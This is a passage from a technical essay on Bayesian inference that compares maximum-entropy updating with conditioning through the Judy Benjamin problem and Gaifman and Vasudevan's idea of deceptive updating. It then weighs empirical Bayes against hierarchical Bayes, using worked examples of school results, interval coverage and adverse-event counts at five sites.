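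The first part of this argument is right. Every larger space does come with a prior over future evidence, and nobody can choose a space without making assumptions. But rules differ importantly in what they let a person expect to learn. One of Yu's illustrative rules places all the probability on the whole numbers on either side of the expected value. A person who follows it can consistently expect to learn each of the values from 1 to 6 with probability 1/6. Maximum entropy allows only one distribution over the evidence, under which the person expects to learn nothing new.

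Yu also warns that a person who insists on a uniform distribution over expected values would have to give up either the uniform prior over faces or a stable rule. Uniform distributions over other quantities, such as the variance, might each require a separate formula. This objection works well against spreading probability evenly over every kind of evidence, but critics of maximum entropy do not need to do that. A single prior over dice implies a distribution for the expected value, the variance and any other property, and a person can condition on all of them in the same way.

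### Judy Benjamin's position on the map

People rarely learn an expected value in daily life, but they often hear conditional probabilities, such as the chance of rain if the wind changes. Bas van Fraassen (1981) based a problem about conditional probabilities on a scene from the film *Private Benjamin*. Judy Benjamin, a soldier, is lost in territory divided into a Red and a Blue region. Each region has a headquarters area and a second area, and she assigns a probability of 1/4 to being in each of the four areas. She then learns by radio that, if she is in Red, the odds are 3 to 1 that she is in its headquarters area, but she does not learn whether she is in Red.

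Most people expect her probability for Red to stay at 1/2. To find the answer that minimises relative entropy, let ρ be her new probability for Red. The message changes the probabilities within Red from 1/2 and 1/2 to 3/4 and 1/4, and the relative entropy of that change is

d = ¾ ln (3/2) + ¼ ln (1/2) ≈ 0.131

This cost counts only in proportion to the probability of Red. The total is therefore

ρ ln (2ρ) + (1 − ρ) ln [2(1 − ρ)] + ρd

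which is smallest when ρ/(1 − ρ) = e^(−d). Red falls to about 0.467, and Blue rises to 0.533.

Odds of 1 to 3 would have had the same effect, as would any odds other than even ones:

| Odds within Red | Probability of Blue |
|---|---|
| Even | 0.500 |
| 2 to 1 | 0.514 |
| 3 to 1 | 0.533 |
| 9 to 1 | 0.591 |
| Certain | 0.667 |

Conditioning gives the last row if Judy learns only that she isn't in Red's second area. That rules out one of four equally probable areas, and two of the remaining three are in Blue. The weaker messages are harder to explain because they don't rule out any area.

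Seidenfeld proved in 1987 that the same thing happens with any prior that gives every possibility some probability. If learning the probability of A given B changes anything, minimising relative entropy lowers the probability of B. Gaifman and Vasudevan found a different proof, which shows why. Moving ρ slightly away from 1/2 adds almost no relative entropy for the split between Red and Blue, since the curve is flat at that point. But the relative entropy from the change within Red is proportional to ρ, so moving a little probability from Red to Blue always reduces the total.

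The effect isn't peculiar to Shannon's measure, because their proof does not depend on logarithms. If we replace the log of each ratio in relative entropy with the ratio itself, the probability of Blue rises to 0.556, which is further from the intuitive answer.

### Two larger spaces for Judy

Adam Grove and Joseph Halpern (1997) analysed the problem using a space whose points are probability distributions over the areas. Yu describes this space as a natural choice for people who ultimately care about their probabilities for the outcomes. If Judy's beliefs about the probability of Red are independent of her beliefs about the odds within Red, learning those odds leaves her probability for Red at 1/2. A flat prior over all distributions on the four areas has this independence.

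Even here the answer depends on exactly what she conditions on. The set of distributions with odds of exactly 3 to 1 has probability zero under a flat prior, so she must start by conditioning on odds that are nearly 3 to 1. If she allows a small error in the share of Red's probability that belongs to the headquarters area, the probability of Red stays at 1/2. If she instead allows a small error in the difference between the headquarters area's probability and three times that of the other Red area, the probability of Red falls to 1/3. The second tolerance is easier to meet when both areas' probabilities are small, so it favours distributions in which Red is improbable. The first seems closer to a message about odds, but "3 to 1" does not specify which tolerance to use.

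Anubav Vasudevan (2020) defended the maximum-entropy answer with a method like Skyrms's, which uses long sequences instead of a prior over distributions. For example, if 100 soldiers are each placed at random in one of the four areas, Red is as likely to contain 48 of them as 52. But the probability of an exact 3-to-1 split within Red is about 0.00025 with 48 soldiers and 0.00014 with 52, because larger groups are less likely to depart so far from an even split. A report of the split is therefore evidence that Red has fewer soldiers. Given such a report, Red's share approaches 0.467 as the total number of soldiers grows.

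This would be a good reason to favour Blue if headquarters had counted soldiers placed at random. But Judy receives an officer's opinion about where she would be if she were in Red, and she has no reason to think that officers give such opinions more often when Red is improbable. Grove and Halpern's model fits her situation better, although the maximum-entropy answer is correct for the imagined soldiers.

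### Deceptive updating

Critics who rely on the Friedman–Shimony theorem assume that people assign probabilities to what they will learn. Gaifman and Vasudevan wanted an argument without this assumption. They call a way of updating deceptive if there is some event whose probability falls whenever the person's beliefs change. Judy's rule is deceptive, since any message about the odds within Red either changes nothing or makes Red less probable.

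Suppose Judy knows this before she turns on the radio. If she thinks the message might change her beliefs, she already knows it can only lower her belief in Red, so her real degree of belief in Red should be below 1/2. If she thinks it can't change them, she has no reason to listen. She only needs to say whether she takes the possibility of a change seriously, not how probable each message is.

The argument can also be made with bets. Judy starts with a probability of 1/2 that she is in Red, so she should accept a $1 bet on Red at even odds. After the message, she should accept a $1 bet on Blue that wins her about 88 cents. The two bets cancel out if she is in Red, but if she is in Blue, she loses about 12 cents overall. She could have known from the start that taking both bets might lose her money and could never make her any.

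Some philosophers object to arguments that combine bets made at different times, since a person may have good reasons to change their mind between them. Gaifman and Vasudevan reply with a version in which Judy accepts all the bets before hearing the message, and some are called off depending on what it contains. She could avoid this argument by refusing to consider how she will respond to the message, but they doubt that her probabilities would then still be her beliefs.

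Expected values can cause the same problem. For an ordinary die, faces two to five have a total probability of 2/3 under the uniform prior. Learning any expected value other than 3.5 lowers this total, for example to about 0.60 if the value is 4.5. Gaifman and Vasudevan prove that this happens whenever a smaller run of neighbouring values has the same average as the whole set.

They also prove that updating from a uniform prior is not deceptive if no smaller set of outcomes has the same average as the whole. A die numbered one to five and eight meets this condition. Their own example, which has a seven in place of the eight, does not, because two, four and five have the same average as all six faces. The Friedman–Shimony theorem still applies to the die with the eight, so maximum entropy conflicts with conditioning, but there is no event whose probability a person can be sure will never rise.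 Deceptiveness is therefore a more serious fault than conflict with conditioning, and it affects fewer cases.

### Choosing a prior after learning the constraint

Jaynes used maximum entropy to choose a prior, but Judy already has one. Someone who has no probabilities before learning the constraint can't contradict earlier beliefs, so the charge of deceptive updating does not directly apply to them.

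Gaifman and Vasudevan give an example in which such a person is hardly better off. A bag contains cheap and expensive apples and cheap and expensive pears, in unknown proportions. Abe is about to learn what share of the apples is expensive, and will then use maximum entropy to choose a prior for the next fruit drawn. He can work out in advance that he will consider an apple no more probable than a pear. If he were going to learn the share of expensive pears instead, he could predict that he would consider an apple at least as probable as a pear. If the share he learns is three quarters, his probability for an apple is 0.467 when the share is of apples and 0.533 when it is of pears.

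Abe's choice of question tells him nothing about how many apples are in the bag, yet it determines which fruit he would rather bet on. Gaifman and Vasudevan call a method that behaves this way "shifty". The die is another example. If someone relabels faces one to six as 4, 5, 6, 1, 2 and 3, the original one and six carry the middle numbers. Learning the expected value of the old labels can only lower the total probability of the original faces two to five, but learning the expected value of the new labels can only raise it.

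This objection is powerful if the choice of question is arbitrary. But if the person has a reason to think one quantity matters more than another, the choice reflects something they know. Gaifman and Vasudevan use this point to defend Jaynes, who required the constraints to include every physical influence actually at work.

Jaynes had such a reason for the die. Opposite faces add up to seven, so their numbers of spots differ by one (three and four), three (two and five) or five (one and six). If the hollows for the spots shift the centre of gravity slightly, the differences in probability between opposite faces should be proportional to these differences. The probabilities then change in equal steps from one to six, which makes the average an appropriate summary.

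If the probabilities change by equal steps from one face to the next, however, the total for faces two to five stays at exactly 2/3. To explain why it should be lower, Jaynes needed further assumptions about how the die was made, which led him to expect the probabilities to follow a curve rather than a straight line. The maximum-entropy distribution curves in the same direction for any expected value other than 3.5, whether or not the person has a physical reason to expect that curve.

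On Gaifman and Vasudevan's interpretation, Jaynes never used maximum entropy to update a prior. He used it to choose a prior, then conditioned on events. If the results showed that he had missed a constraint, he discarded the prior and chose another. This interpretation removes the contradiction between maximum entropy and conditioning because they are used for different tasks. It also limits maximum entropy to people who know a good deal about the process they are studying, and Bayes' rule does not govern the change from one prior to the next.

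### Entropy in the prior over hypotheses

Writers who want one method for everything disagree about whether maximum entropy or Bayes' theorem is basic. Williams, Zellner, Caticha and Giffin treated Bayes' rule as a special case of maximum entropy. Skyrms, Seidenfeld, Good, and Van Campenhout and Cover started from Bayes' theorem. Duncan Foley and Ellis Scharfenaker (2024) also start from Bayes' theorem in *Bayesian Inference and the Principle of Maximum Entropy*, and put entropy into the prior.

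Their hypotheses are whole distributions, such as the possible sets of face probabilities for a die. Before any constraint, the prior density of a distribution q is proportional to e^(H(q)), a weaker form of the prior that Porta Mana described. If N throws have frequencies f, the posterior is proportional to

e^(H(q)) × e^(−N D(f‖q))

Individual observations enter through the second factor, the likelihood. Information about an expected value enters through the prior, which gives little or no weight to distributions that violate the constraint. If the value of the constraint is unknown, it gets a prior too. Updating then proceeds by ordinary conditioning.

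This is clearer than treating a measured average as an expected value, because it does not need the constraint rule. But on its own, the factor e^(H(q)) favors high entropy only weakly. It gives a fair die only six times the density of a die that always lands on six. For a three-sided die with a known expected value of 2.5, the probability of a one is about 0.123 with this factor, compared with 0.125 under a flat prior and 0.116 under maximum entropy. Foley and Scharfenaker get the maximum-entropy distribution itself when the prior has a sharp peak there, which they associate with a system close to statistical equilibrium. In other problems, someone has to decide how strongly the prior should favor entropy.

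The Friedman–Shimony theorem limits how closely any choice of prior can make Bayesian conditioning agree with maximum entropy. Porta Mana's stronger version of the prior, proportional to e^(10H(q)), closely matches maximum entropy when a long record of throws averages 2.5. When the record averages 2, the prior leads to a probability of about 0.35 for throwing a two, while maximum entropy gives 1/3. Multiplying H(q) by a larger number brings the two answers closer together, but it also makes the person more certain, before the first throw, that the average will be 2.

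## Whether the same data may choose the prior and update it

Maximum marginal likelihood uses the data to choose a prior and then again to update it. The Bayesian statistician Dennis Lindley thought this broke the rules of Bayesian inference. In 1969 he remarked that "there is no one less Bayesian than an empirical Bayesian" (quoted in Morris, 1983, *Parametric Empirical Bayes Inference*).

### Lindley's objection

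Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi (2026), in *An Old Look at Empirical Bayes*, restate the objection formally. A Bayesian should have a single joint distribution over everything unknown before seeing the data, and then condition on what the data turn out to be. In the school example, the unknowns include A, the variance of the schools' true averages. The posterior for school i is therefore

p(θᵢ|x) = ∫ p(θᵢ|xᵢ, A) p(A|x) dA

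Empirical Bayes replaces this average with p(θᵢ|xᵢ, Â), where Â is the value of A that makes the results x most probable.

Suppose five schools have results of −1.4, −0.2, 0, 0.2 and 1.4. Their average square is 0.8, which is less than the error variance of 1, so Â is zero. The fitted prior and every posterior then put all their probability on a true average of zero, the national average, leaving no uncertainty about any of the schools. Yet these results are only about twice as probable if A is 0 as if A is 1, which would mean that schools' true averages typically differ from the national average by about a point.

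No joint distribution fixed in advance could lead to these posteriors. With normal errors, any set of true averages might have produced the five results. Someone who is certain after seeing them that all the schools are average must therefore have been certain beforehand, and should have stayed certain if the results had been −2, 0, 1, 1 and 3. The method, however, gives the top school an estimate of 2 for those results.

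The lost uncertainty also has an exact form. If A has a distribution, the posterior variance for a school is

Var(θᵢ|x) = E[Var(θᵢ|xᵢ, A) | x] + Var[E(θᵢ|xᵢ, A) | x]

Empirical Bayes keeps only the first term, evaluated at Â. The second term measures how much the school's estimate would change if A were different. It is proportional to the square of the school's result, so omitting it causes the largest error for schools with exceptional results.

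The two parts of the objection can be separated. Someone could estimate A from four schools and save the fifth school's result for updating, so that no result is used for both when assessing that school. If the fifth school is the one that scored 1.4, the other four have an average square of 0.51, so Â is still zero and the method still rates the school as exactly average. Using the data only once doesn't help here, because the mistake is to treat an estimate from a handful of results as a known fact.

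### How often the intervals miss

An interval's coverage is how often it contains the true value. If the true A is 1, five schools have an average square below 1 about 22% of the time, and the supposed 95% interval then has zero length. Over all possible results, the interval contains a school's true average only about 68% of the time. Coverage rises to about 87% with 20 schools and 94% with 100.

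Polson and colleagues credit Morris, Laird and Louis (1987) and Carlin and Gelfand (1990) with showing that such intervals are too short by an amount that depends on how precisely the data determine the prior. Morris's 1983 paper gives no rate for the uncorrected intervals. It doubts them when there are few groups and proposes a correction. For k schools, an error variance of 1 and a known mean of zero, his formulas become

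B = [(k − 2)/k] × 1/(1 + Â)

sᵢ² = 1 − B + [2/(k − 2)] B² xᵢ²

The estimate is (1 − B)xᵢ, and the 95% interval extends 1.96sᵢ on each side. The factor (k − 2)/k reduces the shrinkage, and the last term widens the interval to account for uncertainty about how much to shrink.

Laird and Louis used the bootstrap, which generates artificial datasets from a fitted model and repeats the estimation on each. The spread of the repeated estimates shows how uncertain the original estimate is. In Polson and colleagues' view, the bootstrap restores the uncertainty that empirical Bayes had left out, which a hierarchical model would have included from the start.

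The table compares the uncorrected method and Morris's correction with hierarchical Bayes, which uses a flat prior for 1/(1 + A). Each entry gives the estimate for one school, with its standard deviation in brackets.

| Number of schools | Average square | School's result | Uncorrected | Morris | Hierarchical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 0 (0) | 0.56 (0.93) | 0.41 (0.62) |
| 5 | 3 | 3 | 2.00 (0.82) | 2.40 (1.02) | 1.68 (0.98) |
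| 100 | 3 | 3 | 2.00 (0.82) | 2.02 (0.83) | 1.98 (0.82) |

Morris tested his intervals on 18 baseball players, predicting each player's batting average for the season from his first 45 times at bat. The usual 95% intervals contained 17 of the 18 true values. Morris's intervals contained all 18 and were 37% shorter. This is good evidence that shrinkage helps, but weak evidence about coverage, since intervals with only 90% coverage would contain all 18 values about one time in seven. Morris also had mathematical and numerical evidence that coverage never falls noticeably below the stated level, but no formal proof. He found the intervals too wide when A is small.

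Another of Morris's examples shows why the uncertainty matters even when the estimates are good. Ty Cobb batted over .400 in three of his 24 seasons, and Morris asked whether his underlying ability ever reached that level or he was lucky. The highest estimate of his ability in any season is .392, so someone who took the estimates as exact would conclude that he was never a true .400 hitter. Morris allowed for their uncertainty, treated the seasons as independent, and put the probability that Cobb was a true .400 hitter in at least one season at about 88%.

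Even a corrected interval depends on the form of the prior. In *Robust Empirical Bayes Confidence Intervals*, Armstrong, Kolesár and Plagborg-Møller (2022) warn that Morris's intervals may have much lower coverage than stated if the true values aren't normally distributed. Their own intervals use the same kind of estimate but are wide enough to maintain coverage for any distribution of true values, and are still close to Morris's in length.

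All these coverage rates are averages over schools. Suppose A is known to be 1, so there is no need to estimate the prior. The 95% interval then contains the true value more than 99% of the time for a school that is exactly average, but only 41% of the time for a school whose true average is 3. Hoff and Tokdar (2025), in *Selective and marginal selective inference for exceptional groups*, point out that a county superintendent may care only about the average rate, while the staff of a school singled out by its results care about the rate for their own school. They also prove that any interval with guaranteed coverage for a group selected because it scored highest must have infinite expected width. Lindley's remedy does not fix the uneven coverage across schools, because shrinkage causes it even when the prior is correct.

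### Good's approximation

Lindley's remedy, which he set out with John Deely in 1981 under the name "Bayes empirical Bayes", was hierarchical Bayes with a proper further prior. Good had the same model in mind but was more tolerant of the shortcut. If ρ(A) is the prior for A, then

p(A|x) ∝ m(x|A) ρ(A)

When ρ is nearly flat, the value Â that maximises the marginal likelihood is close to the most probable value of A. If the marginal likelihood also has a sharp peak, almost all the posterior probability for A lies near Â, so averaging over A gives nearly the same answer as using Â alone. On this view, maximum marginal likelihood is an approximation to hierarchical Bayes, and its accuracy can be judged for each problem.

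Whether the same data may be used both to choose the prior and to update it depends largely on the number of groups. In the table, the uncorrected method and hierarchical Bayes agree closely for 100 schools but not for five. Polson and colleagues give the example of William DuMouchel's system for detecting drug side effects, which estimates a prior from thousands of combinations of drugs and reported events. They say a fully Bayesian analysis gives nearly identical answers in that case.

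Many groups are not always enough, however. If 100 schools have an average square of 0.8, the results are over two million times as probable if A is 0 as if A is 1, so the peak is sharp. But it is at zero, the lowest value A can take, and values slightly above zero remain plausible. Hierarchical Bayes with the same flat prior gives an average school a standard deviation of about 0.25, while the shortcut gives zero.

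### When the two posteriors merge

*Bayes and empirical Bayes* examines whether the shortcut and a full Bayesian analysis eventually agree as measurements of a single unknown θ accumulate. Unlike data from many schools, these measurements reveal θ but not the population it came from.

With enough data, the marginal likelihood of a candidate prior is approximately its density at the true value of θ, multiplied by a factor that is the same for every candidate. Maximizing the marginal likelihood therefore tends to select the prior with the highest density at the true value. If this density is finite, and some regularity conditions hold, the empirical Bayes posterior becomes indistinguishable from the posterior under any smooth prior that does not exclude the true value.

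Suppose the candidates are normal priors with mean 0 and variance λ. If the true θ is 2, the prior density at θ is highest when λ is 4, and the posteriors merge. If the true θ is 0, the density there rises without limit as λ approaches zero. About 68% of the time, however many measurements there are, the estimate of λ is then exactly zero and the posterior collapses to a point at 0. This is the right value, but the person becomes certain of it without good reason.

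A similar failure affects the choice of variables in a regression. James Scott and James Berger considered a prior in which each candidate variable belongs in the model with the same unknown probability. They showed that the estimate of this probability can be exactly 0 or 1, which makes anyone who uses it certain that none of the variables matters or that all of them do.

Petrone, Rizzelli and colleagues (2014), in *Empirical Bayes methods in classical and Bayesian inference*, compared the methods in small samples with a true θ of 2. The hierarchical analyses used different initial guesses for λ, whose ideal value was 4.

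| Measurements | Sample average | Empirical Bayes | Hierarchical, guess of 1/3 | Hierarchical, guess of 4 | Hierarchical, guess of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.835 | 1.809 | 1.683 | 1.805 | 1.821 |
| 50 | 2.009 | 1.999 | 1.951 | 1.999 | 2.005 |

Empirical Bayes most closely matches a hierarchical analysis that starts from an ideal guess of λ. Petrone and colleagues count this in its favour, since it seems to approximate a well-informed Bayesian. But nobody had that information before the measurements. In the hierarchical analysis, an initial guess of 10 for λ still gives a posterior mean of 9.1 after 50 measurements, which shows how little information the data contain about λ. This hardly affects the estimate of θ, because that many measurements outweigh any reasonable prior.

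### The dispute over symmetries

The schools share a prior because we have no reason to treat them differently before seeing their results. Their θs are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them leaves their joint distribution unchanged. Bruno de Finetti proved that an infinite exchangeable sequence behaves as if someone had drawn a distribution g at random and then drawn every θ independently from g, which is the distribution that empirical Bayes estimates.

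Wu, Weinstein and Blei extend the method to data with other symmetries in *Bayesian Empirical Bayes* (2025). In a table of gene activity, for example, one might be willing to reorder the genes or patients but not to shuffle individual entries. In a map of air pollution, shifting all the locations together might make no difference. Each symmetry has its own version of de Finetti's theorem, which determines what kind of object g is. They estimate g by maximum marginal likelihood, or an approximation to it, and use the estimate as if it were known.

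Their method improves the estimates considerably in some cases. They added noise to an image of a handwritten five, then tried to recover the original. The noisy image had an error of 10.29 on their scale. Treating all the pixels as exchangeable reduced this to 3.61, and using symmetries that respect rows and columns reduced it further. At all but the lowest noise level, they also recovered a table of 226 genes in 251 breast-cancer patients more accurately than the ordinary nonparametric method did. But these comparisons use squared error, so they don't show whether the posteriors are wide enough.

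Wu and colleagues present their work as a continuation of Deely and Lindley's. They justify their point estimate of g as easier to compute than a full posterior. They also argue that a single g generated the data, so the posterior for g should concentrate around that g as the data accumulate, but they leave open how much data this takes.

Polson and colleagues reply that Deely and Lindley put a prior on the unknown features of the prior and averaged over them, whereas Wu and colleagues go back to a single estimate. The symmetry helps determine which prior to estimate, but the same problem remains, now for a whole function g instead of a number such as A. Polson and colleagues expect intervals to be too short when the sample is small relative to the complexity of g.

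They are right that a symmetry doesn't remove the uncertainty about g, and it can make the sample smaller than it looks. The handwritten five has 784 pixels but only 28 rows and 28 columns from which to learn how rows and columns vary. Their complaint that there may be no full Bayesian calculation for the method to approximate is less fair, because Wu and colleagues write that calculation out as an average over the posterior for g. But Wu and colleagues don't supply the prior for g that the calculation requires, so nobody can check the approximation until someone chooses one.

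### Putting a prior on the prior

Polson and colleagues recommend giving g a prior such as the Dirichlet process, which is a probability distribution over distributions. Ignatiadis and Kankanala (2026), in *Compound decisions and empirical Bayes via Bayesian nonparametrics*, find that this approach can keep the accuracy that makes empirical Bayes attractive. They study normal observations with unknown means and use a Dirichlet process smoothed by a normal distribution of unknown variance. They prove that the resulting posterior means have nearly the lowest possible squared error, even if the true means are fixed numbers rather than draws from a distribution.

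The fully Bayesian rule is also admissible, meaning that no other rule has lower expected error for some sets of true means without having higher expected error for others. The rule that plugs in the nonparametric maximum likelihood prior is inadmissible. Robbins conceded in 1951 that his own rule was inadmissible too, and suggested that a prior over the whole set of unknown values might lead to a better one. Inadmissibility is a weaker objection to the plug-in rule than poor coverage, because it does not show how much accuracy the rule loses, and the rule has strong guarantees.

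The difference matters more for decisions that depend on uncertainty. Ignatiadis and Kankanala reanalysed estimates of economic mobility for American neighbourhoods from the *Opportunity Atlas*. The fully Bayesian and plug-in methods gave similar estimates for individual neighbourhoods, but the fully Bayesian rankings were much more uncertain, which matters when choosing neighbourhoods to recommend to families. Ignatiadis and Kankanala also cite a 2026 result by Han and Zhang that the coverage error of plug-in intervals may shrink only logarithmically as the number of cases grows. Many economic studies have few cases. One covers 108 firms and another covers 75 nurse practitioners.

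The extra prior still has to be chosen carefully. In Ignatiadis and Kankanala's theorem, the upper bound on the error in the fitted distribution of the observations shrinks roughly like n^(−1/2) if the extra prior gives enough probability to very small amounts of smoothing. If the probability of a smoothing variance below δ falls like e^(−1/δ) as δ approaches zero, the bound shrinks only about as fast as n^(−1/3).

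### Maximum-entropy constraints taken from the data

Maximum entropy faces the same objection if someone calculates the constraints from the data they will later condition on. With a flat reference measure, the normal distribution has the highest entropy of any distribution with mean 0 and variance A. Someone who estimates A as the average square minus 1, and imposes it as a constraint, therefore gets the same prior, posteriors and coverage as with maximum marginal likelihood whenever the estimate is positive. If the average square is 0.8, the constraint requires a variance of −0.2, which no distribution has. Rounding this up to zero would again make every school exactly average.

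The constraint does less damage when it leaves the prior spread out. Suppose a coin lands heads eight times in ten tosses, and someone chooses the maximum-entropy prior, relative to a flat measure, that gives its bias θ a mean of 0.8. This prior is proportional to e^(4.8θ). Updating it on the same ten tosses gives a posterior mean of 0.81 and a standard deviation of 0.10, compared with 0.75 and 0.12 under a flat prior. The person is overconfident because the eight heads count in both the constraint and the likelihood. With 80 heads in 100 tosses, the constraint changes the posterior mean by less than 0.01. *Bayes and empirical Bayes* shows that the posterior can still converge on the true distribution when someone centres part of a flexible prior on the sample average.

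The usual arguments for maximum entropy do not justify using the data twice. The argument that it adds the least information applies only once the constraint is accepted, and an estimated constraint may be far more specific than the data support. The guarantee in the forecasting game likewise holds only if the true distribution satisfies the constraint. A variance estimated from five schools will almost never be exactly right, so the forecaster loses the guarantee.

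Taking the constraint from separate evidence, such as the previous year's results, avoids using the same data twice. But if that evidence also comes from only five schools, the constraint's value is just as uncertain, and an estimate of zero for A would still make every school exactly average whatever the new results showed. One can instead impose the constraint with an unknown value and give that value a prior, as Caticha does for quantities that are relevant but unknown. For the schools, this gives normal priors averaged over A, the hierarchical model that Deely and Lindley recommended.

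## What each justification implies for Bayesian practice

### Event counts at five sites

Five sites in a medical study report 0, 1, 2, 5 and 7 adverse events over the same period. Each count follows a Poisson distribution whose mean is the site's own unknown rate, θ. The site with seven events probably has a high rate, but chance may also have raised its count.

Suppose a registry of similar sites gives a mean rate of m events per period, and nobody knows anything else about how the rates vary. With a flat reference measure on positive rates, the maximum-entropy prior is the exponential distribution

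p(θ) = (1/m) e^(−θ/m)

The likelihood of x events is proportional to θ^x e^(−θ), so the posterior is proportional to θ^x e^(−θ(1 + 1/m)). This is a gamma distribution with mean

E(θ|x) = (1 + x) / (1 + 1/m) = m(1 + x) / (1 + m)

The prior has the same effect as watching the site for another 1/m periods and seeing one more event. If the registry mean m is 3, the estimate for the site with seven events is 6, with a standard deviation of 2.12.

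Someone without a registry can choose m by maximum marginal likelihood. Averaging the Poisson probability of x events over the exponential prior gives

P(x|m) = [1 / (1 + m)] × [m / (1 + m)]^x

The product of these probabilities over several sites is largest when m equals the average count. The average for the five sites is also 3, so the prior and all the estimates are the same as with the registry.

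The agreement disappears when there is only one site. Given only the site with seven events, maximum marginal likelihood sets m to 7, and the estimate is 7 × 8/8 = 7, so there is no shrinkage. Given only a site with no events, it sets m to 0 and makes the person certain that events never happen there.

| Events reported | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate if m is 3 | 0.75 | 1.50 | 2.25 | 4.50 | 6.00 |
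| Estimate if m is 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 3.00 | 4.00 |
| Estimate if each site sets its own m | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 7 |

### Checking the registry mean against the counts

If the registry mean is 1, the estimate for the site with seven events falls to 4. The maximum-entropy rule takes the constraint as given, so it provides no test of that mean. A prior predictive check can test it by comparing the data with the prior's predictions. Under an exponential prior with mean 1, the probability of seven or more events at a site is (1/2)⁷, or 0.008. With a mean of 3, it is 0.13.

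That calculation uses only the highest of five counts, which makes the data look more surprising than they are. A fairer check uses all five. If m is 1, they should total about five events, and the probability of a total of 15 or more is 0.0096. If m is 3, that probability is 0.47. The registry mean of 1 therefore conflicts with the counts even when all five are used.

Evans and Moshonov (2006), in *Checking for Prior-Data Conflict*, say that a prior conflicts with the data when it puts most of its probability on parameter values under which the data are surprising. Their check adds up the prior predictive probabilities of all outcomes no more probable than the observed one. They apply it only to a sufficient statistic, because they prove that, given this statistic, the remaining details of the data have the same distribution under every prior. For example, if a site's seven events all happened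 on one afternoon, that would be evidence against the Poisson model, but not evidence for or against the prior for the rate.

The choice of statistic can decide the result. Under a mean of 3, five counts of zero are the most probable single set of counts, so a check on the whole set finds nothing wrong, even though the probability of five zeros is only 0.001. The same check on the total, which contains all the information in the counts about m, gives a p-value of 0.006.

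The result of Evans and Moshonov's check also depends on the experimental plan. With a flat prior on a coin's bias, the check never finds a conflict if the number of tosses was fixed in advance. If the experimenter instead planned to stop at the tenth head, and it came on the 100th toss, the formula gives a tail probability of 0.1.

A posterior predictive check, which compares the data with predictions made after updating, is a weaker test. *Detecting Conflicts in Evidence Synthesis Models Using Score Discrepancies* (2025) says the check is conservative mainly because it uses the data twice, and describes alternatives that avoid this. For the site with seven events and a registry mean of 1, the probability of seven or more events in another period is 0.15 after updating, so the conflict is easy to miss.

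A conflict may also have little effect on the conclusions. If the site had reported 70 events in ten periods, the prior with mean 1 would look even worse, since the probability of at least 70 events would be 0.001. But the estimate would be 71/11, or 6.5, close to the observed rate of 7. Evans and Moshonov therefore ask separately whether a conflict exists and whether it affects the conclusions.

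### The shape and the scale of the prior

When the sites' own counts supply m, a hierarchical analysis avoids treating an average of five numbers as the true mean. Let B = m/(1 + m), so that the estimate for a site is B(1 + x). With a flat prior on B, the posterior is proportional to

B¹⁵ (1 − B)⁵

B then has a mean of 16/22, so the estimate for the site with seven events is 8 × 16/22, or about 5.82, with a standard deviation of about 2.20. The standard deviation is 2.12 when m is fixed at 3, so the difference is modest here, even though the 95% interval for m runs from about 1.1 to 7.9. The flat prior on B is not neutral either, because it gives m an even chance of being below one event per period, whether a period is a week or a year.

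All these answers use an exponential prior, whose shape came from maximum entropy. Maximum marginal likelihood set only its mean, so the two principles' agreement on 6 does not independently confirm the estimate.

The estimate depends heavily on the prior's shape. The registry gave no information about how much the rates vary, but an exponential distribution's standard deviation equals its mean, and this determines how far each count shrinks. A different reference measure would change the shape. The Jeffreys prior for a Poisson rate is proportional to 1/√θ. Using it as the reference measure, with a mean of 3, gives a prior proportional to e^(−θ/6)/√θ, and the estimate becomes 6.43.

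| Prior with mean 3 | Estimate for seven events | Probability of the five counts, relative to the exponential prior |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 6.00 | 1 |
| Proportional to e^(−θ/6)/√θ | 6.43 | 0.57 |
| Proportional to θe^(−2θ/3) | 5.40 | 1.09 |
| Two rates only, 0.94 and 5.46 | 5.46 | 1.88 |

The last prior makes the counts as probable as a prior of any shape can, but still less than twice as probable as the exponential prior does. Five counts are too few to determine the shape, and the estimate changes more between these priors than between the fixed and hierarchical treatments of m.

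### Marginal likelihood with an information penalty

The penalised rule of Klebanov and colleagues maximises log L(π) − γD(π‖J), so the data affect the prior's shape as well. The penalty on divergence from the Jeffreys prior J comes from the idea behind reference priors, since repeated experiments are expected to add more information to a prior closer to J.

At the maximum, moving a little probability from one value of θ to another cannot improve the total. This condition gives

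π(θ) ∝ J(θ) exp[(1/γ) Σ p(xᵢ|θ) / p(xᵢ|π)]

where p(xᵢ|π) is the marginal probability of count i. The formula has the exponential form of a maximum-entropy solution, but the data supply the functions in the exponent. The chosen prior also appears on the right-hand side, so a computer has to find it numerically.

The effect is easy to calculate if the candidates are limited to exponential priors. The penalty then adds (γ/2) log m to the log marginal likelihood, and the best mean for the five sites is

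m = (15 + γ/2) / (5 − γ/2)

This is 3 when γ is zero and 4 when γ is 2. Choosing γ by predicting each site from the other four, as Klebanov and colleagues recommend, gives about 1.3. The mean is then 3.6 and the estimate for seven events is 6.26. But this choice makes the omitted counts only 12% more probable than no penalty does, so five sites provide little information about γ. If γ reaches 10, there is no best m, because the Jeffreys prior has an infinite total on positive rates and keeps raising the mean. Anyone applying the penalty to rates should set an upper limit on them first.

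Klebanov and colleagues tested their rule on 100 simulated measurements from a prior with two peaks. They estimated the prior on the original scale and again after replacing θ with e^θ. A conventional smoothness penalty gave two incompatible priors, while the information penalty gave the same one both times. That prior also stayed positive over the whole range, so it didn't rule out any value on the basis of a finite sample. They describe three possible ways to extend the rule to several parameters and leave the choice open.

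The statistician Bradley Efron's method divides the work in a similar way. *Flexible Empirical Bayesian Approaches to Pharmacovigilance for Simultaneous Signal Detection* (2025) applies it to counts of suspected drug side effects. The prior covers a grid of possible rates and belongs to an exponential family built from smooth curves. The coefficients maximise the log marginal likelihood minus a penalty on their size. When all the coefficients are zero, the prior is uniform on the grid. *Confidence Intervals for Nonparametric Empirical Bayes Analysis* (2019) notes that such estimates can be useful, but can be biased if the true prior lies outside the family.

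Entropy has a clearer role when the data cannot distinguish between priors. In the example of the thousand coins tossed once each, the likelihood is the same for fair coins and a flat prior, but maximizing entropy relative to a flat reference measure gives the flat prior.

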